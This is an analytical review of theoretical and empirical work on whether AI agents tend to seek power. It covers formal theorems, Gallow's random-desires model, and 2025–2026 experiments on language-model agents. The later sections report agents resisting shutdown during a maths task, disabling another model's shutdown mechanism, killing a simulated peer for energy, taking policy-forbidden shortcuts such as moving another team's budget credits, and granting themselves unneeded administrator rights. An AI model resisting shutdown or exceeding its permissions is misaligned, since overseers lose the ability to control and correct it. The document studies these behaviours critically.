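Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a more basic worry with Turner in an early online exchange. He thought it was a mistake to reason about optimal policies at all. The optimal policy for a human, judged by reproductive success, would probably involve being born with a vast amount of knowledge, but that doesn't help predict what people do. In anything like the real world, finding the optimal policy would take unlimited computation. Ngo compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, which differs from skill even though it can give the same answers in very simple cases.

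Turner defended the theorems as a simplification, like treating a cow as a sphere to work out how it rolls downhill. Ngo answered that some simplifications mislead, like a model that gives the cow infinite mass, so that it reaches the bottom only because it has swallowed the surrounding space. Turner had a better reply about shutdown. People can see that most goals are better served if the agent stays on, so a reasonably intelligent agent should see it too, even if its policy is far from optimal. But Ngo also doubted that the goals a system learns resemble the reward functions in the theorems. Neural networks may readily learn to follow rules but struggle to learn to plan for outcomes.

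*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. It covers any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a utility function, a reward function used in training, or a number. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if permuting the setting can always change a choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If *n* different permutations do this, and never produce the same result from different settings, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

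In their version of Pac-Man, the outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six orders make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits the best, so *n* is 2. For the very patient robot at the fork, *n* is 3. A procedure can be retargetable without maximising utility. For example, one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1 is retargetable, but one that always chooses death is not.

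The condition is general enough to include a procedure that ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random, since that procedure picks a fruit two times out of three. It has no goal, so it isn't staying alive as a means to anything. If this counts as a tendency to seek power, then the tendency is not evidence of instrumental reasoning.

Agents in the same environment can have opposite tendencies, depending on what their settings are about. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose the player will die unless it moves down. If an agent cares about what is on the screen much later, most permutations of its rewards will make it move down, because survival makes many more screens possible. If it cares only about the first move itself, at least four times as many permutations will make it move some other way and die. Turner and Tadepalli accordingly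 consider their results less concerning for agents that are retargetable only over actions.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" speculates that better training methods will be more retargetable. An early deep-learning method called DQN never got out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could have trained it to leave. A later method, Go-Explore, explores well enough that different rewards could send it to different places. This plausibly explains why weak systems show no sign of a tendency to seek power. But a method that can train an agent to pursue almost any goal can also train it to pursue the one its developers want, so the number of bad reward settings matters only to the extent that developers can't tell which ones are good.

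### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses the complaint that training shapes an agent's goals. It considers only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

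Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation where it can choose to shut down. Training did not constrain how much it values states it never visited, so permuting those values gives another goal that fits the training. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, if the agent is patient enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit will lead it to avoid shutdown, where *n* is the number of states it could reach and keep returning to. With the three rooms behind the door, that is at least 3/4.

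The proof assumes that none of the states from training are reachable from the new situation, and that rewards are never negative. It also assumes that the agent can collect the reward for being off only once but the reward for a room repeatedly, which favours staying on. If γ = 0.95 and the robot takes two steps to reach a room, a room with a reward of 0.1 is worth more than an off state with a reward of 1. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't have this bias, because their agent keeps collecting the reward for being off.

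Krakovna and Kramar turn the fraction into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal at random from those that fit. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner 2024) quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who give a reason to doubt such assumptions. Suppose we train a network to add four-digit numbers using a sample of sums. Each sum outside the sample has thousands of possible answers, only one of them right, so nearly all the functions that fit the sample are wrong almost everywhere else. If training picked one of these functions at random, networks would never learn to add. But they do, so training must favour some functions heavily over others.

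Belrose and Pope were criticising a different argument, about AI systems that secretly scheme against their developers, but their point applies equally to goals that fit the training. The proportion of such goals that avoid shutdown is not the probability that a trained system will avoid it, though that probability could still be high. The CoinRun agent learned something other than what its developers intended, and training may favour shutdown-avoiding goals or work against them.

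| Result | What the authors prove | What one must assume to apply it to a real AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | In environments with the right symmetries, at least as many permuted goals favour the larger set of options as the smaller one | The system behaves optimally for some reward function, its environment has those symmetries, and its goal is like a random permutation |
| Turner and Tadepalli | If a procedure is retargetable in *n* ways, at least *n* times as many permuted settings lead to the larger set | Training is retargetable over outcomes, and the setting the developers choose is like a random permutation |
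| Krakovna and Kramar | In a new situation, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead to avoiding shutdown | The system learns a goal, training picks it at random from those that fit, and the new situation is entirely unlike training |

Turner now agrees with much of the criticism. In May 2023 he added a note to his post about the theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main reason is that he had misunderstood what rewards do. In modern reinforcement learning, a reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network, so the trained agent need not want reward. In his 2024 essay, Turner wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems, and he described the papers from 2021 and 2022 as irrelevant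 counting arguments.

He also added a note to the exchange with Ngo, saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting for understanding agents that plan using a utility function of their own, rather than agents that are optimal for the reward function they were trained on. On that reading, the mathematics doesn't need to change, but applying it requires evidence about what goals AI systems have and how they plan, which he also asks for in his later article on AI psychology.

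## An agent with randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires, represented by a utility function, are chosen at random, and works out what she would choose if she were perfectly rational. He counts an act as convergent if she has more than a 1 in *n* chance of choosing it from *n* available acts. This test is easy to pass, since an act she chooses 26% of the time from a menu of four would qualify. Gallow still finds that most of the goals on Bostrom's list fail, and he concludes that the thesis is "mostly false".

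He tests the pursuit thesis, not the weak thesis. If he is right, the pursuit thesis can't be a tautology, because tautologies are never false.

### Drawing desires at random

Sia's utility function gives a number to every *world*, or way things might turn out. Gallow draws these numbers at random and independently of one another. The average is the same for every world, and a number is as likely to be a given amount above it as the same amount below it. Spinning a wheel marked from 0 to 100 once for each world would meet these conditions.

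It matters a lot how much a world includes. Suppose Sia can fetch milk on foot or by bicycle. If the only worlds are "the milk arrives" and "the milk doesn't arrive", either act could lead to either world. Gallow calls this a *small-world* decision. In a *grand-world* decision, each world could result from at most one act, usually because the world includes a record of what Sia did. "The milk arrives by bicycle" and "the milk arrives on foot" are then different worlds, and she may value one at 90 and the other at 15.

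In a small-world decision, some acts can never be uniquely best. Suppose three buttons each bring about a different world for certain, and a fourth picks one of those worlds at random. The fourth button is worth the average of the three worlds' values, which is never higher than the highest of them. In the grand-world version, Sia might prefer the fourth button because she likes surprises. Gallow proves that every act in a grand-world decision is the unique favourite for infinitely many sets of desires. For example, Sia might value every world in which she performs the act at 1 and every other world at 0.

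Gallow thinks grand worlds are the right ones for an argument about catastrophe. If Sia wants to calculate digits of pi and considers taking a break to reuse humanity's atoms, we shouldn't rule out in advance that she would prefer to keep calculating.

### When Sia chooses once

Gallow's central result (Proposition 3) is that, for any two acts A and B, Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A. This is true in both small and grand worlds, because replacing each value *v* in a set of desires drawn from the wheel with 100 − *v* gives an equally likely set that reverses her preference. For example, she is as likely to prefer seizing a data centre to leaving it alone as she is to prefer leaving it alone.

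So no act with definite consequences can have more than an even chance of being her unique favourite, because she would have to prefer it to every alternative, and she prefers it to any given alternative only half the time.

This is consistent with Tarsney's proof that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger of two option sets, because Tarsney compares sets of options while Gallow compares single acts. An agent with a larger set can choose the option that suits her, and can choose a different one when her desires are reversed.

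Among three or more acts, Sia somewhat favours those that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to bring about one world is worth a single random number. An act that could lead to any of four equally likely worlds is worth the average of four random numbers, which tends to be middling. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best of the available acts, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the quantity

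‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia performs A. It is 1 for the certain act and 0.5 for the act with four equally likely worlds. Proposition 4 is that, if all her desires follow the same bell curve, her chance of choosing an act in a grand-world decision rises with this quantity.

The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. If one act has a certain outcome and each of the other two could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, she chooses the first with a probability of about 40% and the others with a probability of about 30% each.

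By Proposition 5, in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, Sia chooses each act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This is because each act has an even chance of beating any one of its *n* − 1 rivals, and beating one makes it no less likely to beat the others. With three acts, each has between a 25% and 50% chance of being chosen. With 11 acts, the minimum falls to 1 in 1,024.

None of this is very reassuring about safety. Failing Gallow's test means only that instrumental reasoning doesn't raise an act's probability above an equal share among the available acts. If one of four available acts would be disastrous, a random Sia has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing it. Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about".

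Gallow doubts that a preference for certainty favours anything on Bostrom's list. Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer, so improving her own mind seems to leave more to chance. One reader of his draft suggested that she would want to eliminate other agents because they make the world less predictable. Gallow answered that a plan to eliminate people depends on how they respond, which may be hard to predict. He adds that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but neither answer is at all likely.

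### When Sia chooses in stages

Larger effects appear when one choice leads to another. Suppose Sia sees five prizes, one a day. She can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one, and if she reaches the fifth day she has to take the last prize. If her desires for the five all have the same distribution, each prize is her favourite with probability 1/5. She therefore takes the first prize with probability 1/5 and waits with probability 4/5. (Gallow's basic conditions allow her desires for some prizes to vary more than others. In that case, the chance that she waits could be anywhere from 1/2 to 15/16.)

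Sia is just as likely to prefer "take the first prize" to "wait and take the third" as the reverse. But four of her five plans begin with waiting, so she will probably wait first. Gallow concludes that, other things equal, Sia will tend to make choices that allow her more choices later.

Something similar happens in computer chess. Programmers have built engines that score positions at random, and the ones that looked further ahead beat those that looked less far. They tended to choose moves that left them more moves later, because a larger set of future positions is more likely to include one with a very high score. This helped them win because having plenty of moves is an advantage in chess.

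Gallow finds a similar tendency for Sia to keep her present desires. In his example, she first decides whether to change her desires and then chooses *a* or *b*. If she changes them, she will want *a* and choose it. If she keeps them, she can choose whichever she now prefers. The possible outcomes are therefore "changed, with *a*", "kept, with *a*" and "kept, with *b*". She keeps her desires if either of the last two is better than the first. When the values of the outcomes have the same distribution, the probability of this is 2/3.

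If she cared only about getting *a* or *b*, the figure would be slightly higher. Half the time she would prefer *b* and keep her desires to get it. The other half she would be indifferent, and if she settled those cases by tossing a coin, she would keep her desires 3/4 of the time overall. Either way, she benefits from keeping her desires because changing them would remove one of her options. In a different decision, changing them might be useful. For example, if Sia wants only paperclips and someone offers her a large supply on condition that she stops wanting them, she has a good reason to accept.

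*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. On this view, an agent that drops a goal has not failed to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. But Sia decides before the change, while she still has her old desires, and choosing a future that those desires rank lower would not maximise her expected utility. Gallow's result therefore relies on the standard assumption that an agent ranks futures by the desires it has when it chooses, and a machine might not reason that way.

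The preference for later choices can also put Sia's life at risk. Gallow imagines that she can take a safe option, which guarantees her survival and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a 1 in 6 chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If the game allows at most two rounds, she has three plans: take the safe option at once, play once and stop, or play twice. Two of these involve playing the first round. The safe plan leaves the least to chance, which makes her slightly more likely to choose it. If her desires follow the same bell curve, she plays the first round about 64% of the time.

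The example shows that having more possible choices later isn't the same as being more likely to survive. But it depends on an unusual rule that the safe option ends the game, so if Sia takes it, she survives with nothing left to decide. Surviving usually leaves an agent with many more choices. If the safe option led to a hundred more decisions, the same tendency would favour taking it. Gallow accepts that whether Sia protects herself depends on the details of her situation.

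He is equally cautious about what the tendency means for humanity. People might threaten Sia's future choices, but other agents also create choices, and a world without them might leave her with fewer. Thorstad points out that an agent can value keeping its options open without valuing this enough to cause a catastrophe. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

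### Is there anything like a resource in the model?

Gallow posted a draft of his paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, for comments in 2023. One commenter objected that none of its models contained an act resembling those on Bostrom's list, so the paper could hardly show that Sia wouldn't perform them. The commenter proposed a model that did contain one, in which a thousand numbers describe the world at each of a million time steps and Sia has random goals about how those numbers change. She can make small changes to them immediately, or first develop technology that makes her later changes larger. The commenter thought that most such agents would clearly develop the technology first.

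Gallow replied that he had proved results about every decision, not just one model. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, even if one begins with acquiring power. More plans might begin that way, which would favour acquiring power, but those plans might also be less predictable, which would count against it. He said he had no idea which effect would be larger in the commenter's example.

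The commenter answered that we should ask whether Sia's best plan is likely to *begin* with improving technology, rather than compare two complete plans. Her best plan could almost always begin that way even if she is equally likely to prefer either of any two particular plans. That is correct, and Gallow's own prizes have the same structure.

In a smaller example, Sia chooses between a working typewriter and a broken one, then makes three keystrokes, each A or B. The working typewriter can produce eight different pages, from AAA to BBB. The broken one leaves the page blank whatever she presses. If she cares only about the page, and her desires for the nine possible pages have the same distribution, she takes the working typewriter with probability 8/9. She is still as likely to prefer a blank page to ABA as to prefer ABA to a blank page, so Proposition 3 holds, but it gives us no reason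 to expect her to pass up useful equipment.

If the worlds are grand, each one includes the keys that Sia presses. Pressing A, A and B on the broken typewriter then leads to a different world from pressing B, B and A, even though both leave a blank page. Each typewriter now has eight possible worlds. If the values of all 16 worlds have the same distribution, she takes the working typewriter with probability 1/2. The tendency to favour later choices doesn't raise this probability, because both typewriters give her three keystrokes to choose.

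Gallow and the commenter could therefore agree about all the mathematics. The commenter's random goals were about the state of the world over time, while Gallow allowed Sia to care just as much about her own actions.

The typewriters also count against Gallow's verdict that the thesis is mostly false. He supports it by saying that, for most of the items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which a random Sia is no more likely to pursue them than not. But exceptions don't refute a claim about "a wide range of situations". To show that most decisions are like this, Gallow would need to say how common different decisions are, and he says he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to them. He does show that random desires and perfect rationality are not enough to establish the pursuit thesis. One also needs premises about the decision the agent faces.

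### What the goals are about

Anyone who wants to defend the thesis from general principles therefore faces a dilemma. Convergence may disappear if goals can be about anything, including the agent's own acts. But if goals can only be about results, convergence may be so easy to prove that it seems to follow from that restriction alone.

Turner worked through a case like this, in which an agent can change one pixel of an image at a time. One of its possible first moves freezes the image, so nothing it does afterwards can change it. The typewriters allow the same comparison with smaller numbers.

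| What Sia's desires distinguish | Possibilities with the broken typewriter | Possibilities with the working typewriter | Chance that she takes the working one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the page is blank, ends in A or ends in B | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Everything on the page | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Everything on the page and every key she presses | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

Convergence is strongest in the middle row, where Sia cares about the whole sequence of letters. It is weaker when she cares only about the last letter, because she is then indifferent to most of what the working typewriter can do. Turner found the same order in his own case. So convergence vanishes when goals also distinguish between acts that have the same visible results, not merely when they concern a long history.

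Allowing such goals has a serious drawback, because every possible way of behaving then serves some goal perfectly. A robot that twitches at random for an hour has done exactly what is best for an agent that wants to make those twitches in that order. Knowing that the robot is rational and has a goal, in this sense, therefore tells us nothing about what it will do. The pursuit thesis is then a substantive claim about these agents, but it is false.

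If Sia's desires are about the page alone, predicting her choice requires little more than counting the different pages each typewriter can produce. The result is almost built into the setup, but it still depends on the working typewriter being able to produce more pages than the broken one. If the broken typewriter came with a paintbox that could produce 20 different pictures, most agents with random desires would choose it, for the same reason that they would enter Thorstad's Dreamland.

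The distinction between acts and results is also less sharp than it appears in the table. If a camera films Sia's hands, her keystrokes leave a record whichever typewriter she uses, and an agent that cares about the recording has 16 results to choose from. As with the ten dreams, the number of results depends on which differences the agent cares about.

Several people who commented on Gallow's draft objected to the assumption that Sia's values for different worlds are independent, because they expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Someone who likes tea in a blue cup, for example, will probably like it in a green one. Proposition 3 doesn't need independence, because reversing all of Sia's desires still works when similar worlds have similar values. The other results depend more on the assumption. If she values all blank pages alike, whatever keys she pressed, the chance that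 she takes the working typewriter rises from 1/2 towards 8/9. If she also values all typed pages alike, it falls back to 1/2.

Tarsney treats all outcomes symmetrically without assuming independence, so tea in a blue cup has to be as closely related to a thunderstorm as to tea in a green cup.

### Which goals are realistic?

Gallow is right that Sia might not want to interrupt her calculations. But drawing a separate value for every history makes the much stronger assumption that she cares as much about which keys she presses as about everything that results from pressing them. People are rarely like that. Someone typing a letter to a friend wants it to be legible and doesn't mind which finger types the *e*. If Sia cares a little about her keystrokes and a great deal about the page, her chance of taking the working typewriter stays close to 8/9.

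In his exchange with Ngo, Turner gave a reason to expect something similar of artificial agents. He shared the intuition that drawing goals at random over entire histories of the universe might not lead to convergence, but he pointed out that rewards in machine learning are much simpler, because there is usually no way to grade exact histories. A typical reward function scores what the agent observes at each step and adds up the scores. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every tile its camera shows to be clean. Any method that earns a point today will probably earn more tomorrow, so the robot does better if it stays in working order and keeps control of its camera. It would not have this reason to do so if it were rewarded for following one exact sequence of movements.

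This is a good argument about the reward functions people write, but a weaker one about what trained agents want because, as Turner later stressed, an agent trained with a reward doesn't necessarily want that reward. He also suggested that simple goals might tend to be power-seeking, but goals about acts can be simple too. For example, "Never press B" is easier to state than most goals about the contents of a page.

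Developers have a reason to want some goals of this kind. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety will depend largely on AI systems being motivated to reject options for rogue behaviour, and that these motivations concern actions more than long-term outcomes. Such a system might leave a working typewriter alone because it belonged to someone else, however much it wanted to type.

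A system that refuses to use harmful means can still have instrumental goals. An agent that refuses to steal a typewriter still has a reason to get one, and may buy one, borrow one or repair the broken one. What it will do depends on how many of the harmful ways of getting a typewriter its rules cover and how reliably it follows them. We can't learn either of these things by choosing its goals at random. Another commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only distribution over goals that isn't arbitrary is the one that training produces, and that it is far from obvious that this distribution is dangerous.

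## Tests on language-model agents

Researchers can now watch what trained systems do instead of drawing goals at random. A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command on a computer, sees the result and chooses again. In 2025 and 2026, several teams put such agents in situations where gaining extra resources or staying switched on might be useful, and counted how often the agents tried to do either.

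Those counts are evidence about the pursuit thesis. Testing the weak thesis would require giving the same agent more time, money or computing power on a broad sample of tasks and measuring how often it did better.

### Does having more help?

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of an agent running on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent had to cross a grid of squares to reach a goal square. In one layout, it needed a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. Another layout had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one of them. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on these grids, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without the key.

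A gap of about four runs in a hundred could easily be chance. If it is real, it is a small exception to the rule that an extra option never hurts. Tarsney proved that rule for agents that always choose the best strategy. Such an agent would ignore the useless key. The language-model agent picked it up in 67% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the paths would do so about half the time.

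Arghal and colleagues built the grid with the locked door so that the key was necessary, so their result is no evidence about whether keys are useful in general. The designers of most of the experiments below also chose tasks in which a resource would help and then watched whether agents took it, so the weak thesis is true in those tasks by construction. A real test of the thesis would use tasks chosen without knowing whether the resource helped, and would allow for tasks in which having more of it is worse, as when a model given longer to think abandons a right answer.

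Comparing agents that happened to use different amounts of a resource is a poor way to test whether the resource helps. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models a series of maintenance jobs on a Linux computer, with up to 25 turns for each job. Grok-4 Fast tended to give up on hard jobs after four or five turns, and it completed between 31% and 43% of jobs depending on the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed between 75% and 81%. Grok might have done better if it had persisted, but Claude may just be better at the work. A fairer comparison would run one model on the same jobs with limits of 5, 10 and 25 turns.

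### Three explanations for one action

Suppose an agent asked to summarise some reports takes an extra hour of computing time. There are three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The agent may have worked out that the extra time would help. It may be imitating the human text it learned from, in which people often want more time. Or it may be following the prompt, which told it, or seemed to tell it, to take the time.

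| Explanation | When the agent should take the resource | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | When the resource helps with the agent's goal, whatever the goal is | Making the resource useless |
| Imitation of human text | When the situation resembles ones in which people take such things | Changing the scene so that the resemblance disappears |
| Obedience to the prompt | When the instructions call for it or seem to | Rewording the instructions |

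An experiment can distinguish instrumental reasoning from other explanations by varying both the agent's goal and the usefulness of the resource. For example, one agent could have the goal of translating a novel, another of counting the birds in a set of photographs and a third of finding a large prime number. The experimenters could offer each agent a second computer, which in half the trials can't run the software the agent needs. If the agents take the computer when it works and leave it when it doesn't, whichever goal they have, instrumental reasoning is the best explanation. If they take it equally often either way, they are probably not taking it for its usefulness. The wording and rules have to stay the same throughout, since otherwise obedience could produce the same pattern.

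### A shortcut that stops being useful

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) came closest to this design. They gave ten models seven office-style jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine was due to shut down. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits out of another team's budget. Each job also had eight versions, and every model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers identified shortcuts mainly by checking the state of the computer afterwards, so their count doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their motives.

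The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or about 5%. The table gives counts for six of the eight versions, calculated from the reported rates and differences.

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids the shortcut, and the official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but the prompt calls success critical | 4 |
| The policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
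| Policy permits the shortcut, and it is useful | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, and the official procedure doesn't work | 37 |

When policy permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it was useful and once if it wasn't. Obedience can't easily explain the difference, because the shortcut was permitted in both cases. Imitation can't easily explain it either, because the scene was otherwise much the same. This is the best evidence in these studies that language-model agents take things because those things are useful.

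The other counts fit this explanation. When the official procedure worked, agents completed 98.9% of jobs, so a shortcut could hardly improve their chances. When it didn't work, the shortcut was the only way to finish, and agents took it about nine times as often. Calling the job critical didn't make the shortcut more useful, and it had no effect on how often agents took it.

The same experiment also measures how often agents pursue something that would help them. Even when the shortcut was the only way to finish the job, agents did not take it in 173 of 210 runs. In one budget job, two agents tried the official measures and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. The credits were equally useful to both agents, but the rule against taking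 them influenced GPT-5.5 more than GLM-5.1. A similar rule influences Thorstad when he declines to rob a bank.

That weight is easy to change, at least in some models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, so Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues retested them on three of the jobs. With the official procedure blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. After a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, they took it in 4 of 18.

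The study varied usefulness, but each job had its own shortcut, so the results can't show whether the same resource attracts agents with different goals. The researchers acknowledge that evidence about usefulness within a task doesn't by itself establish convergence across final goals. The cases were also concentrated, with three of the seven jobs producing 73 of them.

The experiment with a key gives a similar result for a simpler object. Arghal and colleagues found that their agent picked up the key in 100% of runs when the key opened a door and in 17% when there was no door. Some of the 17% may have been accidents, since stepping on the key's square was enough to collect it. But three quarters of the agent's wrong moves in the grids with no door were towards the key. Keys are worth collecting in most games, and the agent may have learned to associate them with progress. So the key's usefulness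 explains most of what this agent did, and imitation may explain some of the rest.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known experiments on self-preservation come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Thorstad describes the version by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who had 13 models work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

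The rate of resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the instructions. When models were instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and it was unclear which mattered more. The team stated the priority clearly and explained that the models could comply by asking for the next problem as usual. Thorstad reports that resistance then disappeared in all three models tested, even when the models were told they would be wiped and replaced. The team also tested asking for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models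 complied every time.

This is strong evidence that these models had no survival instinct powerful enough to override clear instructions. It is much weaker evidence against the argument about the coffee robot, which doesn't depend on an instinct. A model that has to finish a list of problems benefits from staying on only until it has submitted the last answer, and the resistance stopped at that point. But a model that was only trying to follow its instructions would also stop resisting then, because the two instructions no longer conflict once the answers are in.

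Obedience to an unclear prompt is therefore the best explanation, but it includes a step of instrumental reasoning: the prompt supplied the goal, and the model inferred that being shut down would get in the way. A better prompt should remove the resistance if it comes only from the prompt, but might not be enough if training had given the model a goal of its own. Grok 4's 72% shows that a plain instruction to comply can fail, although a stronger one mostly worked.

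Thorstad has other reservations about using these results in an argument for catastrophe. The results come from a single task in which nobody would have been harmed, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

Fortune (2026) describes another DeepMind finding, in which scheming and sabotage for the sake of self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the researchers left language stressing the goal's importance out of the prompt. Businesses hardly ever use such language in real prompts. In *Instrumental Choices*, however, calling success critical made no difference. Perhaps emphasis matters more when it seems to settle a conflict between instructions than when a written policy has already settled it.

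### Agents that act as if they want to live

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no task in most experiments. The agents lived on a grid, where every action used energy and an agent that ran out of energy died. In one test, the experimenters put two agents side by side with little energy left and no more available. Agents running on GPT-4o attacked and killed the other agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the experimenters added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, the figure fell to 16.7%.

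The percentages in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, the attacks fell from five trials to one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. Among the other models, two Gemini models attacked in half of their trials, GPT-4.1 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy.

Instrumental reasoning is a poor explanation here. The agents had no assigned goal that survival would serve, and the extra sentence didn't change what energy could do for them. Masumori and Ikegami argue that the models absorbed ways of thinking about survival from human writing. That seems right, though the prompt probably contributed by listing killing another agent as a way to get energy and asking each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". A model that continues a story about a starving creature will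 often have the creature fight for food, but may well do something else if the story is about a game.

In another of their tests, the agents did have a task, to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o went for the treasure every time when the way was safe, but only a third of the time when it had to cross a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. Masumori and Ikegami treat this as self-preservation overriding the task. This is almost the reverse of the coffee robot's case, because an agent that turns back from the poison survives without getting the treasure, so its survival doesn't help it complete its task. Imitation explains the retreat better, though an agent might also have read the warning as an instruction to keep out. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro headed into the poison every time.

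Models also sometimes protect other models, which the thesis gives little reason to expect unless the other model is useful. Dawn Song and her colleagues at the University of California studied this behaviour, which they call peer preservation. In one of their scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model with which it had previously interacted well. Song told Fortune that the prompts said nothing about the importance of completing a task, so the objection to goal-stressing prompts doesn't apply. A second Fortune article (2026) gives possible explanations, including that models have picked up a human tendency to protect others or are generally averse to harming other agents.

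If a model would protect a stranger for reasons like these, it might protect itself for the same reasons. So an experimenter who sees a model avoid shutdown can't assume it did so as a means to something else. It would help to check, as the DeepMind team did, whether the model still avoids shutdown when staying on is no longer useful.

### Taking more than the job requires

Azarm and colleagues set out to measure power-seeking directly. They define it as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the assigned task requires. A language model acting as judge read the records of 2,800 jobs and flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40. The rate, corrected for the judge's errors, ranged from 0% for Grok-4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

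These low rates are only weak evidence against the pursuit thesis, because the definition of power-seeking leaves out taking resources that are useful for the job. For example, an agent counts as power-seeking if it gives itself extra administrator rights while creating a user account that can read some log files, a job that doesn't need those rights. An agent that took resources only when they were useful would score zero, and so would an agent with no interest in resources. The extra rights might have been useful later, since each agent did ten jobs in a row on the same machine and knew the names of the jobs to come. But ten short jobs leave little time for that, and Azarm and colleagues suggest testing agents over days or weeks.

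In some runs, they also warned the agent in the prompt that it would be terminated if fewer than 70% of its tests passed. The judge flagged 2% of jobs when the prompt had no special warnings and 1% when it had only this warning. The warning did lead Claude Opus 4.6 to keep checking its score and go back to repair earlier failures. At one point it explained that it was at 69% and wanted to get above 70%. This is a kind of self-preservation, and Claude's explanation has the form of instrumental reasoning. But an obedient agent would do the same, because the operator wanted the tests to pass.

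Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score came from starting later jobs unasked. It saw their names in the queue and guessed what they involved, which Azarm and colleagues put down to hallucination. They also found that agents sought power in 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1% of those that took five or fewer. Instrumental reasoning would lead to this pattern, because a stuck agent has more use for extra help. But a stuck agent may also be confused, and the study can't show which was responsible.

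To test whether the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to carry on despite signals to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs. These runs also showed that a model can produce the behaviour the benchmark measures just by following instructions.

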